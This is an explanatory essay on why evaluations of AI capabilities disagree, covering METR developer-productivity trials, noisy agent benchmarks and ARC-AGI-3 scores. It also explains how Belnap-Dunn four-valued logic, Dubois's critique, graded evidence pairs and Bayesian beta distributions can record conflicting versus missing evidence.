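People soon posted that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, but Bowley (2026) pointed out in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR had not said this. Both of the later intervals include zero change. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any speedup, mainly because some tasks and people never entered the study.

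By late 2025 many programmers didn't want to work without AI, and some refused to take part in the study. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because random assignment might force them to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

A study can underestimate how much time AI saves if programmers hold back tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. The study finds a saving of 12.5% if the programmer holds back two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, and no saving if the programmer holds back all four.

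Random assignment makes the tasks done with AI comparable to those done without it, but it can't correct for tasks that nobody submitted. Programmers also abandoned some tasks after learning they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, work without AI looks faster than it was.

For these reasons METR thinks its estimates probably understate the speedup. METR is likely right about the effect of the missing tasks, but the study had other problems whose effect on the estimates is harder to guess. METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may explain some of the refusals. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any single task took.

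Something probably changed between the two studies. If they were independent, chance would produce a swing from 19% longer to 18% shorter only about 2% of the time. They aren't quite independent, since ten people took part in both, and selection may have affected the second figure. But METR's interviews also suggest that AI helped more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

METR learned about the held-back tasks by surveying its participants, and the recorded times alone would not have revealed them. An evaluator who reads a human trial should therefore check how many people declined to take part, how many tasks participants held back and how many they left unfinished. One remedy METR is considering is to give everyone the same fixed tasks, which stops people from choosing but makes the tasks less like their own work. Another is to assign each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without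 it. People would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who dislike working without AI would be more likely to decline to take part.

### Different tasks under one name

Before METR's first trial, experiments had mostly found that AI speeds programmers up. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers built a simple web server, some of them with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Becker and colleagues, who ran the METR trial, give the speedup as 56%, but note that the task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the model's training data. Their own participants were changing projects of about a million lines of code, which they knew well. AI could easily help with the first kind of work and hinder the second. The tools also differed, so the two studies don't show how much of the difference in results comes from the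 task.

Evaluations of the same capability can disagree because the capability's name doesn't specify what to test. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks whether the chess computer Deep Blue would be "good at chess" if it could beat a world champion but lost to an amateur. Both results would be valid, and the answer would depend on which opponents the tester picked.

Two evaluations of the same agents can disagree because they test different mixes of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Suppose one team tests the agents on a workload that is four-fifths monitoring and one-fifth serving code, and another team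 reverses the proportions. At OpenAI's rates, the first team would report 68% and the second 36%, even though the agents and their success rate on each type of task are the same. The teams' results would agree if both reported them by task type.

Sometimes the two results don't measure the same quantity. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, while METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. One person can write code much faster while the company still waits for experiments to finish. METR gave the polls little weight, partly because the staff had put little effort into their answers. There is another reason to doubt them, since programmers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong about whether AI had made them faster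 or slower.

Outsiders can't do much to check the twofold figure either. According to Infobae, Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers speed up.

### Too few observations

Chance affects tests of a model working alone, as it does small human trials like Active Site's. Sediqin and colleagues ran 50 of their tasks five times with each agent. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks moved between pass, partial credit and failure. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, 68 of 180 recorded passes changed to a failure in at least one of five runs.

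The average score changed by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 because lucky and unlucky runs cancelled out. Two testers could therefore agree on a model's overall score but disagree about which tasks it can do. That disagreement matters little for a leaderboard but a great deal if one of the tasks is dangerous.

Noise is most misleading when someone picks the best of many attempts. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but on verification their gains turned out to be random noise, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. If an agent tries 20 useless changes and chance typically moves each timing by about half a percent, the best of the 20 will on average look almost 1% faster. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1% in METR's test, so telling a lucky change from a good one requires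 timing the chosen change again several times.

### Results that age

Two sound evaluations can also disagree because they come from different months. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% in November. A June report that OpenAI's models could barely play these games would have been correct when written but out of date by September.

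Results that disagree because of their age often disagree for other reasons too. ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of scores, gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per release, 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. The July score comes from the standard setup and the September score from the adapted one, so the 92-point difference reflects the change of setup as well as the eight weeks between releases. With the standard setup for both, the gain is 55 points, which is still very large.

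Results may now be going out of date faster than they used to. OpenAI puts its agents' success on two-to-four-hour research tasks at 23% in March 2026, half the October figure. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the middle of that range is right, a result that once stayed current for a year now does so for about six months. This affects human trials most because they take so long to run. Becker and colleagues tested the tools available from February to June 2025 and warned at the time that later models might speed up the same programmers.

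Failures become outdated faster than successes. If a model solved a problem a year ago, its successors can usually solve it too, so the old result is still useful evidence. A year-old failure is weak evidence about a current model, and the only real way to check is to rerun the test on that model.

### Disagreements that remain

Many disagreements disappear once the claim specifies the setup, the task and the date. GPT-6.2 Astra gets a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 when it can keep its reasoning and 70.3% when it can't, and these results are compatible. So are the results of the biology studies, where models helped novices a great deal with tasks at a computer but had no detectable effect on whether they completed the laboratory tasks.

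But narrowing a claim can make it less useful. A government wants to know whether language models make dangerous biology easier, and neither of the narrow claims is enough to answer that question. METR could likewise limit its claim to tasks that programmers were willing to do without AI. Selection would then be much less of a problem, but few people want to know about only those tasks.

Evaluations can disagree even when the model, tasks and conditions are the same. Sediqin and colleagues measured the stability of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two separate rounds of testing, with the same configuration and five runs per task. In the first round, 22 of 87 tasks gave unstable results (25.3%). The second round covered only 50 of those tasks, but 23 were unstable (46.0%), which is more than the first round found in all 87.

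Some of this disagreement arises because each task was run only five times. A model that passes a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five runs and looking stable, and a 41% chance of looking unstable, so two rounds of testing will often disagree about that task. But over 50 tasks this chance variation should mostly even out, and the confidence intervals for the two rates barely overlap. Something may also have changed between the rounds that the configuration didn't record. Sediqin and colleagues published both figures and suggest using more runs.

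Suppose the claim is that Sonnet 4.6 gives stable results on at least 70% of these tasks. The first round supports this, with 75% stable, and the second contradicts it, with 54%. If more runs brought the two rates together, the disagreement would have been noise. If the rates stayed apart after every check in the table, the verdict on this claim would be "conflicting", however narrowly it was worded.

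## How does four-valued logic record conflicting and missing evidence?

In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap published two papers, *How a Computer Should Think* and *A Useful Four-Valued Logic*, about a machine that answers questions from a database. Several people supply the data, and eventually two of them disagree. Belnap wanted the machine to keep giving sensible answers when that happened.

When two rounds of testing disagree about how stable Claude Sonnet 4.6 is, an evaluator still has to draw conclusions about everything else in the report, and ordinary logic makes this hard.

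### One contradiction, any conclusion

In classical logic, the ordinary kind, every statement is either true or false and never both. Anyone who accepts a contradiction can also derive every other statement from it, which logicians call explosion. Suppose one team reports that a model helps novices in the laboratory, another reports that it doesn't, and somebody enters both findings in a database. The derivation below follows a well-known proof by C. I. Lewis.

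| Line | Statement | Why it follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model helps novices, and the model does not help novices | the two findings joined together |
| 2 | The model helps novices | line 1 includes it |
| 3 | The model helps novices, or the model can fly a helicopter | if A is true, "A or B" is true |
| 4 | The model does not help novices | line 1 includes it |
| 5 | The model can fly a helicopter | line 3 offers two options and line 4 rules one out |

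The database contains nothing about helicopters, yet the same five lines would also prove that the model can't fly one. Line 5 uses disjunctive syllogism, the rule that "A or B" and "not A" together give B.

A person would stop at line 1, but software that draws conclusions from thousands of records may not notice that two of them contradict each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paraconsistent logic, contradictory data are common because operators make mistakes and databases draw on several sources. Techniques for removing contradictions have limited uses, and no algorithm can find every contradiction. The entry therefore favours a logic that can cope with undetected ones.

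A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction in it does not entail every other statement. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, applied such a logic to 940 statements about medication safety, using a language model as a source. They found 92 contradictions, which did not spread to other statements.

### Separate records for and against

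For each claim, Belnap's machine records whether any source has reported it true and, separately, whether any source has reported it false. These two yes-or-no records give four possible values. Classical logic needs only one record, because a claim that isn't true must be false.

| Value | What the sources have reported | As a set | Verdict on a capability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | only that the claim is true | {true} | supported |
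| False | only that the claim is false | {false} | contradicted |
| Both | some that it is true, others that it is false | {true, false} | conflicting |
| Neither | nothing either way | { } | unsettled |

A claim with the value True may still be false. Omori and Wansing (2019), in *New Essays on Belnap-Dunn Logic*, explain the value as "told only true", meaning that somebody has reported the claim and nobody has denied it.

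The value Both on a capability claim records only that some evidence supports the claim and some counts against it. It doesn't mean that the claim is true and false at once. Some philosophers, including Graham Priest, think that certain contradictions are true, but Belnap and J. Michael Dunn, the logicians after whom Belnap-Dunn logic is named, resisted reading Both that way. Dunn argued that people often believe or assert contradictory things, and logicians need a way to describe what follows when they do.

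In 1959 Belnap used eight values to study which statements follow from others when the premises have to be relevant to the conclusion. Timothy Smiley pointed out that four would be enough, but the four did not yet have an intuitive meaning. Dunn's 1966 dissertation supplied the logic's central idea by separating the conditions that make a statement true from those that make it false, so that a statement could meet either set, both or neither. Dunn presented this in a talk in 1969 and published it in 1976, and Belnap then added the computer and its sources. Logicians also call the result first-degree entailment, a name that comes from Belnap's earlier work.

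Belnap and Dunn's four-valued logic has separate values for a gap, where a claim is neither true nor false, and a glut, where a claim is both. A three-valued logic has only one middle value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* describes two such logics, which have the same tables for "not", "and" and "or". The middle value is naturally read as a gap in Stephen Kleene's logic and is a glut in Priest's. An evaluator who used one value, such as "inconclusive", for both missing evidence (a gap) and conflicting evidence (a glut) would lose a distinction they need, because the remedies differ. If sound studies disagree, someone should check their scoring, elicitation and selection, but if no study is decisive, someone should run a larger one.

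Basu (2026), in *How a computer might think*, reads "Neither" as "not known yet" and gets logics that behave differently from Belnap and Dunn's. For a capability claim, "Neither" covers both cases where nobody has run a test and cases where several tests have been inconclusive. The logic treats these alike, so the evaluator has to explain which one applies.

### Two ways to rank the values

The information order ranks the values by how much the sources have reported, with Neither at the bottom, True and False above it, and Both at the top. New reports only add to the record, so they can only move a claim up this order. If one study supports a claim, the claim's value is True. If a later study contradicts it, the value becomes Both, and further studies can't change that. The value falls only if somebody removes a study from the record, for example after finding a scoring error.

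The truth order ranks the values by how favourable they are to the claim. False is at the bottom, True is at the top, and Both and Neither are in between. Both and Neither are not ranked against each other, because a claim with the value Both has more evidence for it than a claim with the value Neither, but also more evidence against it.

*A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Kato, 2026) uses the four values to analyse strategic conflicts, in which an analyst may have contradictory intelligence about an opponent's options, or none at all. The model grades each move as definite, credible or possible, and every credible move should also count as possible. An earlier definition tied the grades to the truth order, with Both as the cut-off for "credible" and Neither as the cut-off for "possible". Because the truth order does not rank Both and Neither against each other, a move with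 the value Both was credible but not possible. Kato fixed this by listing the values that each grade accepts.

Colouring the four verdicts from red to green also requires ranking "conflicting" against "unsettled". The logic doesn't rank them, so the order has to be based on something else, such as the consequences of being wrong.

### "Not", "and" and "or"

Dunn's rules for combining claims have two parts each, because evidence for a claim and evidence against it are separate matters.

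- "Not A" has evidence for it when A has evidence against it, and evidence against it when A has evidence for it.
- "A and B" has evidence for it when A and B each do, and evidence against it when at least one of them does.
- "A or B" has evidence for it when at least one of them does, and evidence against it when A and B each do.

"Not" therefore swaps True and False but leaves Both and Neither unchanged. For example, if studies conflict over whether a model helps novices, they also conflict over whether it fails to help them. The tables for "and" and "or" follow from the same rules.

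| A and B | B is True | B is Both | B is Neither | B is False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A is True** | True | Both | Neither | False |
| **A is Both** | Both | Both | False | False |
| **A is Neither** | Neither | False | Neither | False |
| **A is False** | False | False | False | False |

| A or B | B is True | B is Both | B is Neither | B is False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A is True** | True | True | True | True |
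| **A is Both** | True | Both | True | Both |
| **A is Neither** | True | True | Neither | Neither |
| **A is False** | True | Both | Neither | False |

Most of the entries are what one would expect, but Both and Neither give False when joined by "and" and True when joined by "or". Suppose the claim is that a model helps novices plan an experiment and also helps them carry it out. Studies conflict about planning, and nobody has decisive evidence about carrying it out. The whole claim gets the value False because there is evidence against it and none for it. A study that found no help with planning counts against the whole claim, while evidence for the claim would have to support both halves.

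Kato calls this a pessimistic way to resolve the two kinds of ambiguity, and has confirmed the algebra of "and" with the proof checker Lean. The proof shows that the table is coherent, but an evaluator still has to decide whether the result is useful to a reader. On its own, "contradicted" is a misleading verdict on the longer claim, because the evidence on one half conflicts and the other half has hardly been studied. The evaluator should print the verdict on each half next to the combined verdict.

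### What still follows

In Belnap and Dunn's logic, a conclusion follows from some premises if there is evidence for the conclusion whenever there is evidence for every premise, whatever values the basic claims have. There is evidence for a claim if its value is True or Both, which logicians call the designated values. Belnap's own definition required the conclusion to always rank at least as high in the truth order as the premises joined by "and".

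*Belnap's Four-Valued Logic and De Morgan Lattices* (Font, 1997) proves that the two definitions agree. It also shows that the logic stays the same if the designated values are True and Neither, because swapping Both and Neither everywhere leaves the tables unchanged. So in a valid inference, if every premise has evidence for it, the conclusion does too, and if no premise has evidence against it, the conclusion has none either.

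To show that a classical rule fails, it is enough to find one set of values that breaks it.

| Classical rule | Values that break it | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion: from "p and not p", infer q | p is Both, q is False | Both | False |
| Disjunctive syllogism: from "p or q" and "not p", infer q | p is Both, q is False | Both, Both | False |
| Excluded middle: "p or not p" always holds | p is Neither | none | Neither |

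Explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies every claim, fails in four-valued logic. If p is Both, then "not p" is also Both, and so is "p and not p". If q is False, there is evidence for the contradiction but none for q, so q does not follow.

Disjunctive syllogism fails with the same values. "Not p" is Both, and "p or q" is also Both because p is Both and q is False. Each premise has evidence for it, but q has none. Lines 1 to 4 of the helicopter proof remain valid, but line 5 fails.

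Dunn used to tell students that line 5 holds because one of p and q is true, and "not p" shows that it isn't p. In the 1969 talk, which Omori and Wansing print in full, Dunn recalls a student shouting that p *was* the true one and that Dunn should look again at the assumption. Dunn agreed. Someone who assumes a contradiction has assumed both p and "not p", so "not p" can't rule p out.

Excluded middle fails because a claim may have no evidence. If p is Neither, so is "not p", and so is "p or not p". In the 1969 talk, Dunn at first required every sentence to be true, false or both, which keeps excluded middle valid. But under that requirement any contradiction entails "q or not q", even if q is unrelated to it. To avoid this, Dunn suggested allowing sentences with no truth value. If p is Both and q is Neither, "p and not p" has evidence for it and "q or not q" doesn't, so the inference fails.

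Font draws the stronger conclusion that the logic has no theorems, meaning no statements that hold whatever the evidence. If every basic claim is Neither, every combination of them is Neither too. This seems right for a logic of evidence. Without any tests, there is no evidence for either half of "The model can do the task or it can't", even though the statement is true.

Many ordinary steps remain valid. "A and B" still gives A, A still gives "A or B", and "not (A and B)" is still equivalent to "not A or not B". The main drawback is losing disjunctive syllogism, which people use all the time. For example, an evaluator may reason that either the grader is broken or the agent failed, and since the grader isn't broken, the agent must have failed.

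That argument breaks down only when the evidence about the grader conflicts. If all the evidence is against "the grader is broken", that claim is False, and "the grader is broken or the agent failed" has the same value as "the agent failed", so evidence for one is evidence for the other. Omori and Wansing also mention a variant, exactly true logic, in which only True is designated. Disjunctive syllogism holds there because a claim with evidence on both sides does not qualify as a premise.

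Carnielli, Frade and Rodrigues (2024), in *Analytic proofs for logics of evidence and truth*, offer a more precise fix. They allow for evidence that supports a false claim, and they add a mark for claims on which the evidence is conclusive. Classical logic applies to the marked claims, while the others can still take any of the four values. After one valid success, an evaluator could mark "the model has solved this problem at least once" and leave "the model solves such problems reliably" unmarked.

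The logic also lacks a satisfactory "if ... then" because, as Omori and Wansing note, "not", "and" and "or" are not enough to define one. A policy such as "if the model reaches the threshold, strengthen the safeguards" therefore has to be a separate rule for acting on a verdict.

### Turning numbers into values

Belnap's computer receives reports that a claim is true or false, but evaluations produce numbers. A coding rule has to translate one into the other, and the logic has nothing to offer on how to choose it. A reasonable rule for the claim "the uplift is at least t", where t is a number that the evaluator chooses, uses the confidence interval:

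- the result counts for the claim if the whole interval is at or above t;
- it counts against the claim if the whole interval is below t;
- otherwise it doesn't count.

The claim then gets the value True if the results that count all support it, False if they all oppose it, Both if some support it and others oppose it, and Neither if no result counts.

In the invented spreadsheet trials, with a threshold of five percentage points, the small trial doesn't count and the large one counts against the claim.

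Under this rule, two studies can conflict only if one interval lies entirely at or above t and the other lies entirely below it. If the intervals overlap, no t gives Both, and any t well inside the overlap gives Neither.

Chance alone rarely produces a conflict between two sound studies of the same quantity. A 95% interval lies entirely below the true value about 2.5% of the time, and entirely above it about as often. If the claim is true, a conflict requires at least one of the two intervals to be too low, which happens at most about 5% of the time. The same limit applies if the claim is false. So if two studies conflict under this rule, the evaluator should suspect that they measured different things or that one is flawed.

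This protection weakens as studies accumulate. If the true uplift is exactly t, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of twenty sound studies will count against the claim. An evaluator with that many results should use wider intervals, or nearly every well-studied claim near its threshold will be recorded as "conflicting".

### The biology studies

The two largest studies of novices and biology show how much the rule matters. Zhang and colleagues found an interval from 2.63 to 6.87 for novices working at a computer, and Hong and colleagues found 0.24 to 2.62 for novices in a laboratory. An evaluator might treat both as evidence on the single claim that models multiply novices' success by at least t.

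This calculation is only an illustration, because the studies measured different outcomes. The computer study's interval is for the odds of a correct answer, and the laboratory trial's is for the chance of completing three laboratory tasks.

| Threshold t | Computer study | Laboratory trial | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | for | doesn't count | True | supported |
| 2 | for | doesn't count | True | supported |
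| 2.625 | for | against | Both | conflicting |
| 3 | doesn't count | against | False | contradicted |
| 7 | against | against | False | contradicted |

The value is Both only if the threshold t is above 2.62 and no higher than 2.63, and nobody would choose a threshold in that range in advance. Although the studies produced opposite headlines, their results conflict under this rule for almost no value of t.

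Even that narrow conflict depends on the choice of measure. About 5% of the answers were correct without models, and at that baseline an odds ratio between 2.63 and 6.87 means accuracy rose by a factor of roughly 2.4 to 5.3. This interval overlaps the laboratory trial's, so no threshold gives Both. Thresholds between about 2.4 and 2.6 give Neither.

Now suppose the evaluator uses a careless rule that counts any statistically nonsignificant result against the claim. At t = 1, the claim is that models don't reduce novices' success. The computer study still counts for it. The laboratory trial's interval includes 1, so its result isn't significant and counts against the claim. The verdict changes from "supported" to "conflicting", although the data are the same.

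The careless rule also treats weak studies as strong evidence. If models had doubled the odds of success, Hong and colleagues' trial would have missed the effect about 64% of the time, and the careless rule would have recorded each miss as evidence against the models. A smaller trial would have missed it even more often. Under the interval rule, a sound trial counts against a true claim at most about 2.5% of the time, whatever its size.

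Comparing only the headline rates causes a similar problem. Sediqin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two rounds and found it stable on 75% of tasks in one and 54% in the other. The rounds conflict over whether the model is stable on at least 70% of tasks only if the evaluator ignores the uncertainty in these rates. The 95% intervals, calculated from the task counts, run from about 65% to 83% and from about 40% to 67%. The first interval includes 70%, so the 75% result doesn't count for or against the claim. The second is entirely below 70%, so the 54% result counts against it. The verdict is therefore "contradicted", at least until more runs narrow the intervals.

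Much of the reported conflict between evaluations probably comes from this kind of coding. Evaluators should check whether a conflict remains after applying the interval rule before they look for a cause in the models or the participants.

Even with a sensible coding rule, a badly drawn claim can produce an uninformative verdict. At t = 1 the combined verdict on the biology studies is "supported", but all of the support comes from the computer study, so a reader worried about laboratory work would learn nothing from it. Separate claims about computer and laboratory work would be more informative.

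| Threshold t | Models help novices at a computer | Models help novices in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | supported | unsettled |
| 2 | supported | unsettled |
| 3 | unsettled | contradicted |

Like the coding rule, the threshold t has to be fixed before the results come in. The combined verdict changes from "supported" at t = 2 to "contradicted" at t = 3, so anyone who sets t afterwards can decide the verdict.

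## Is a conflicting verdict better than a probability or a pooled score?

A verdict of "conflicting" leaves out most of what the studies measured. An evaluator could instead give a probability that the claim is true, or combine the studies into one estimate. Both keep more of the numbers but can hide disagreement between the studies. One critic also argues that the logic behind the "conflicting" verdict is mistaken.

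### Dubois's objection

Didier Dubois, a computer scientist who studies reasoning under uncertainty, argued in *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* (2008) that Belnap's logic confuses truth values with states of information. A properly stated capability claim is either true or false. "Conflicting" and "unsettled" describe what people have found out about it, and Dubois thinks such descriptions don't belong in truth tables.

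Dubois (2010), in *Degrees of Truth, Ill-Known Sets and Contradiction*, explains why. Suppose someone flips a coin and covers it. "It landed heads" and "it landed tails" are both unknown. "Heads or tails" is certain, but "heads or heads" is still unknown. Each joins two unknown statements with "or", and a truth table uses only the values of the parts, so it must give both the same value, which will be wrong for one of them. Belnap's table gives Neither for both, which is wrong for "heads or tails".

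Combining conflicting and missing evidence causes more trouble. Suppose tests conflict over whether a model can find software bugs, and nobody has tested whether it can fix them. "It can find bugs" is Both and "it can fix bugs" is Neither, so "it can find and fix bugs" is False.

Dubois allows that this result can be defended, because one tester denies the longer claim and nobody supports it.

The defence fails at the next step. "Not" leaves Both and Neither unchanged, so every combination of the two abilities gets the same value.

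| Description of the model | Value of the part about finding bugs | Value of the part about fixing bugs | Value of the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds bugs and fixes them | Both | Neither | False |
| Finds bugs but can't fix them | Both | Neither | False |
| Can't find bugs but can fix them | Both | Neither | False |
| Can't find bugs or fix them | Both | Neither | False |

One of these descriptions must be true. But "or" gives False when all its parts are False, so "one of these four descriptions is true" is also False. Dubois calls this "hardly acceptable". This happens because the tables merge denials from people who disagree. The tester who saw the model fail to find bugs denies the top two descriptions, and the tester who saw it succeed denies the bottom two, so neither denies all four.

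*A capacity-based framework encompassing Belnap–Dunn logic for reasoning about multisource information* (Ciucci and Dubois, 2019) avoids this by keeping each source's statements separate. For any claim, the method checks whether at least one source's statements imply it and whether at least one source's statements imply its opposite. The two answers give four possible statuses, which match the four verdicts. In the bug example, the method still rejects each of the four descriptions, but it supports "one of the four is true" because any source's statements imply it.

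The difference can matter in an ordinary report. Suppose one tester concludes that a model can find bugs but not fix them, and another concludes the reverse.

| Claim | Verdict from the truth tables | Verdict from each tester's statements |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds bugs | conflicting | conflicting |
| The model fixes bugs | conflicting | conflicting |
| The model does both | conflicting | contradicted |
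| The model does at least one | conflicting | supported |

The testers agree that the model does at least one of the two things and that it doesn't do both. The truth tables don't preserve this agreement, so an evaluator who needs a verdict on a compound claim should go back to the studies and check what each one implies about it. Dubois's objection doesn't affect verdicts on single claims, because those don't depend on the tables.

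### Replies to Dubois

Wansing and Belnap replied to Dubois in *Generalized truth values* (2010), and Dubois answered them in the same issue with *Author's response to Wansing and Belnap's Generalized truth-values* (2010). A generalized truth value is a set of ordinary truth values. For example, the value Both is the set of true and false. Such a value can record what somebody has been told, and people can pass these records on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes a network in which one computer reports to another. The number of values grows from 4 to 16 and then to 65,536, but the rules of inference for "not", "and" and "or" stay the same.

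That makes the four values reasonable as records of reports, but it doesn't change the tables, so all four descriptions of the bug-finding model would still be False.

Genito and Gerla (2013) treat the values as information about truth values, and suggest that this may answer Dubois. This seems the right way to read a verdict, but it relies on Dubois's distinction between truth values and information about them. An evaluator who accepts that distinction has little reason to trust the tables for longer claims.

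The logics of evidence and truth, which Carnielli and Rodrigues introduced in 2015, distinguish having evidence for a claim from the claim being true. In these logics, asserting a claim means only that there is some evidence for it. They include the logic that Carnielli and colleagues use, which has a mark for claims that obey ordinary logic.

Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello explain in *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (2026) that a claim can carry the mark even if nobody knows whether it is true. Their example is a mathematical conjecture, which is certainly either true or false but not both.

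The mark repairs the bug example. If the evaluator marks "the model can fix bugs", then "it can or it can't" holds for fixing. Combined with the existing, if limited, evidence that the model finds bugs, this gives evidence for "it finds bugs and fixes them, or finds bugs and can't fix them", and so for "one of the four descriptions is true". The evaluator can't also mark "the model can find bugs" while the tests disagree, because the mark would restore explosion for that claim and the conflicting evidence would then imply everything.

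### Degrees of evidence

Belnap's logic treats ten strong studies and one weak study alike, as long as they point the same way. Graded pairs are more sensitive. They give a claim one number for the evidence in its favour and another for the evidence against it, both between 0 and 1. Nakamura, Drummond and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Evidence Sources in Paraconsistent Logic*, set out the two usual summaries of a pair:

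- the degree of certainty is evidence for minus evidence against;
- the degree of contradiction is evidence for plus evidence against, minus 1.

A positive degree of contradiction means too much evidence on both sides, and a negative one means too little. The pairs (0.8, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.1) both have a certainty of 0.1, but their degrees of contradiction are 0.5 and −0.7. This difference distinguishes a well-studied dispute from a claim that hardly anyone has studied.

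This works only if the two numbers come from different evidence. Nakamura and colleagues found that most applications calculate the evidence against a claim as 1 minus the evidence for it, and then combine several sources. For example, if one study puts the evidence for a claim at 0.9 and another puts it at 0.2, the evidence against it is calculated as 0.1 and 0.8. Nakamura and colleagues prove that when sources are combined this way, the sign of the contradiction depends on the combining rule and not on the data.

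| Combining rule | Evidence for | Evidence against | Degree of contradiction | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the smaller number on each side | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.7 | evidence is missing |
| Take the larger number on each side | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | evidence conflicts |
| Take the smaller "for" and the larger "against" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | neither |

Every row uses the same studies. In their work on student assessment, Nakamura and colleagues propose taking the two numbers from separate sources. They use exam results as evidence that a student has met the course's aims and poor participation as evidence that the student hasn't. An AI evaluator could similarly use successful runs as evidence that a model has a capability and failures under strong elicitation as evidence that it doesn't.

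The degree of contradiction can never be positive if we calculate it from the share of studies that support a claim and the share that contradict it, because these shares can't add up to more than 1. If five studies support the claim and five contradict it, the degree of contradiction is zero.

Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad (2020), in *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts*, extend Belnap and Dunn's logic with probabilities. As Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2024), in *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic*, describe it, the extension divides the possibilities into four parts: pure belief, pure disbelief, conflict and uncertainty. Here is an invented case with ten test reports on one claim:

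| What a report contains | Number of reports | Part | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only evidence for the claim | 3 | pure belief | 0.3 |
| Only evidence against it | 2 | pure disbelief | 0.2 |
| Evidence on both sides | 4 | conflict | 0.4 |
| No relevant evidence | 1 | uncertainty | 0.1 |

A report picked at random has a 0.7 probability of containing evidence for the claim and a 0.6 probability of containing evidence against it. In ordinary probability, the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, but here the two numbers add up to 1.3. The extra 0.3 is the pair's degree of contradiction, which equals the conflict minus the uncertainty.

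Two sets of reports can therefore have the same pair even when their four parts differ. For example, the pair would be 0.5 and 0.5 if five reports had evidence on both sides and five had none, and also if five were clearly for the claim and five clearly against it.

Dubois's objection has influenced this work. Dunn's earlier version calculated the probability of "A and B" from the probabilities of A and B, which Borja Macías and colleagues say relied on the problematic assumption that the claims are independent. Klein and colleagues dropped the assumption, and Bílková and colleagues follow them, citing Dubois. If half the reports support A and half support B, the share that supports both could be anything from none to half, so an evaluator has to look at the reports to find it.

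These probabilities describe the sources, so a value of 0.7 for "the model can do the task" doesn't mean that the model has a 70% chance of being able to do it. Estimating that chance requires ordinary probability.

### The Bayesian alternative

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, argue that probabilities that add up to 1 can't distinguish ignorance from conflict. They asked four older OpenAI models to rate statements for truth, indeterminacy and falsity, and told them the ratings didn't have to add up to 1. The total was above 1 in 66 of 100 answers. This shows that models will give totals above 1 when the prompt allows it, which is weak evidence about what probability can express.

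A single probability can be the same whether an evaluator has no evidence or evenly balanced evidence. Suppose the claim is that a model succeeds on at least half of its attempts at a task. An evaluator with no evidence might give this a probability of 50%, and one who has seen 50 successes and 50 failures would also give it 50%.

But a Bayesian usually starts from a distribution, which gives a probability to every possible success rate. The standard choice is the beta distribution. Beta(1,1) treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Each success adds one to the first number and each failure adds one to the second, so 50 successes and 50 failures turn Beta(1,1) into Beta(51,51).

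| | Beta(1,1) | Beta(51,51) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts seen | 0 | 100 |
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| 95% credible interval | 2.5% to 97.5% | 40% to 60% |
| Probability that the rate is between 40% and 60% | 20% | 96% |
| Average after ten more successes in a row | 92% | 54% |

Beta(1,1) and Beta(51,51) are both centred on one half, but Beta(1,1) is spread evenly over every possible rate, while Beta(51,51) is concentrated near the centre. Ten straight successes would greatly change the estimate of someone who had seen no attempts, but would barely change that of someone who had seen 100. *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation* (Goertzel, 2021) gets a similar result by averaging the four values over many situations, which gives a claim a strength and a confidence that reflects how much evidence there is.

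So a full distribution separates ignorance from plentiful, balanced evidence. But balanced evidence is not the same as conflicting evidence. Fifty successes in 100 attempts are good evidence that the model succeeds about half the time. They support the claim that it succeeds at least 30% of the time and contradict the claim that it succeeds at least 70%.

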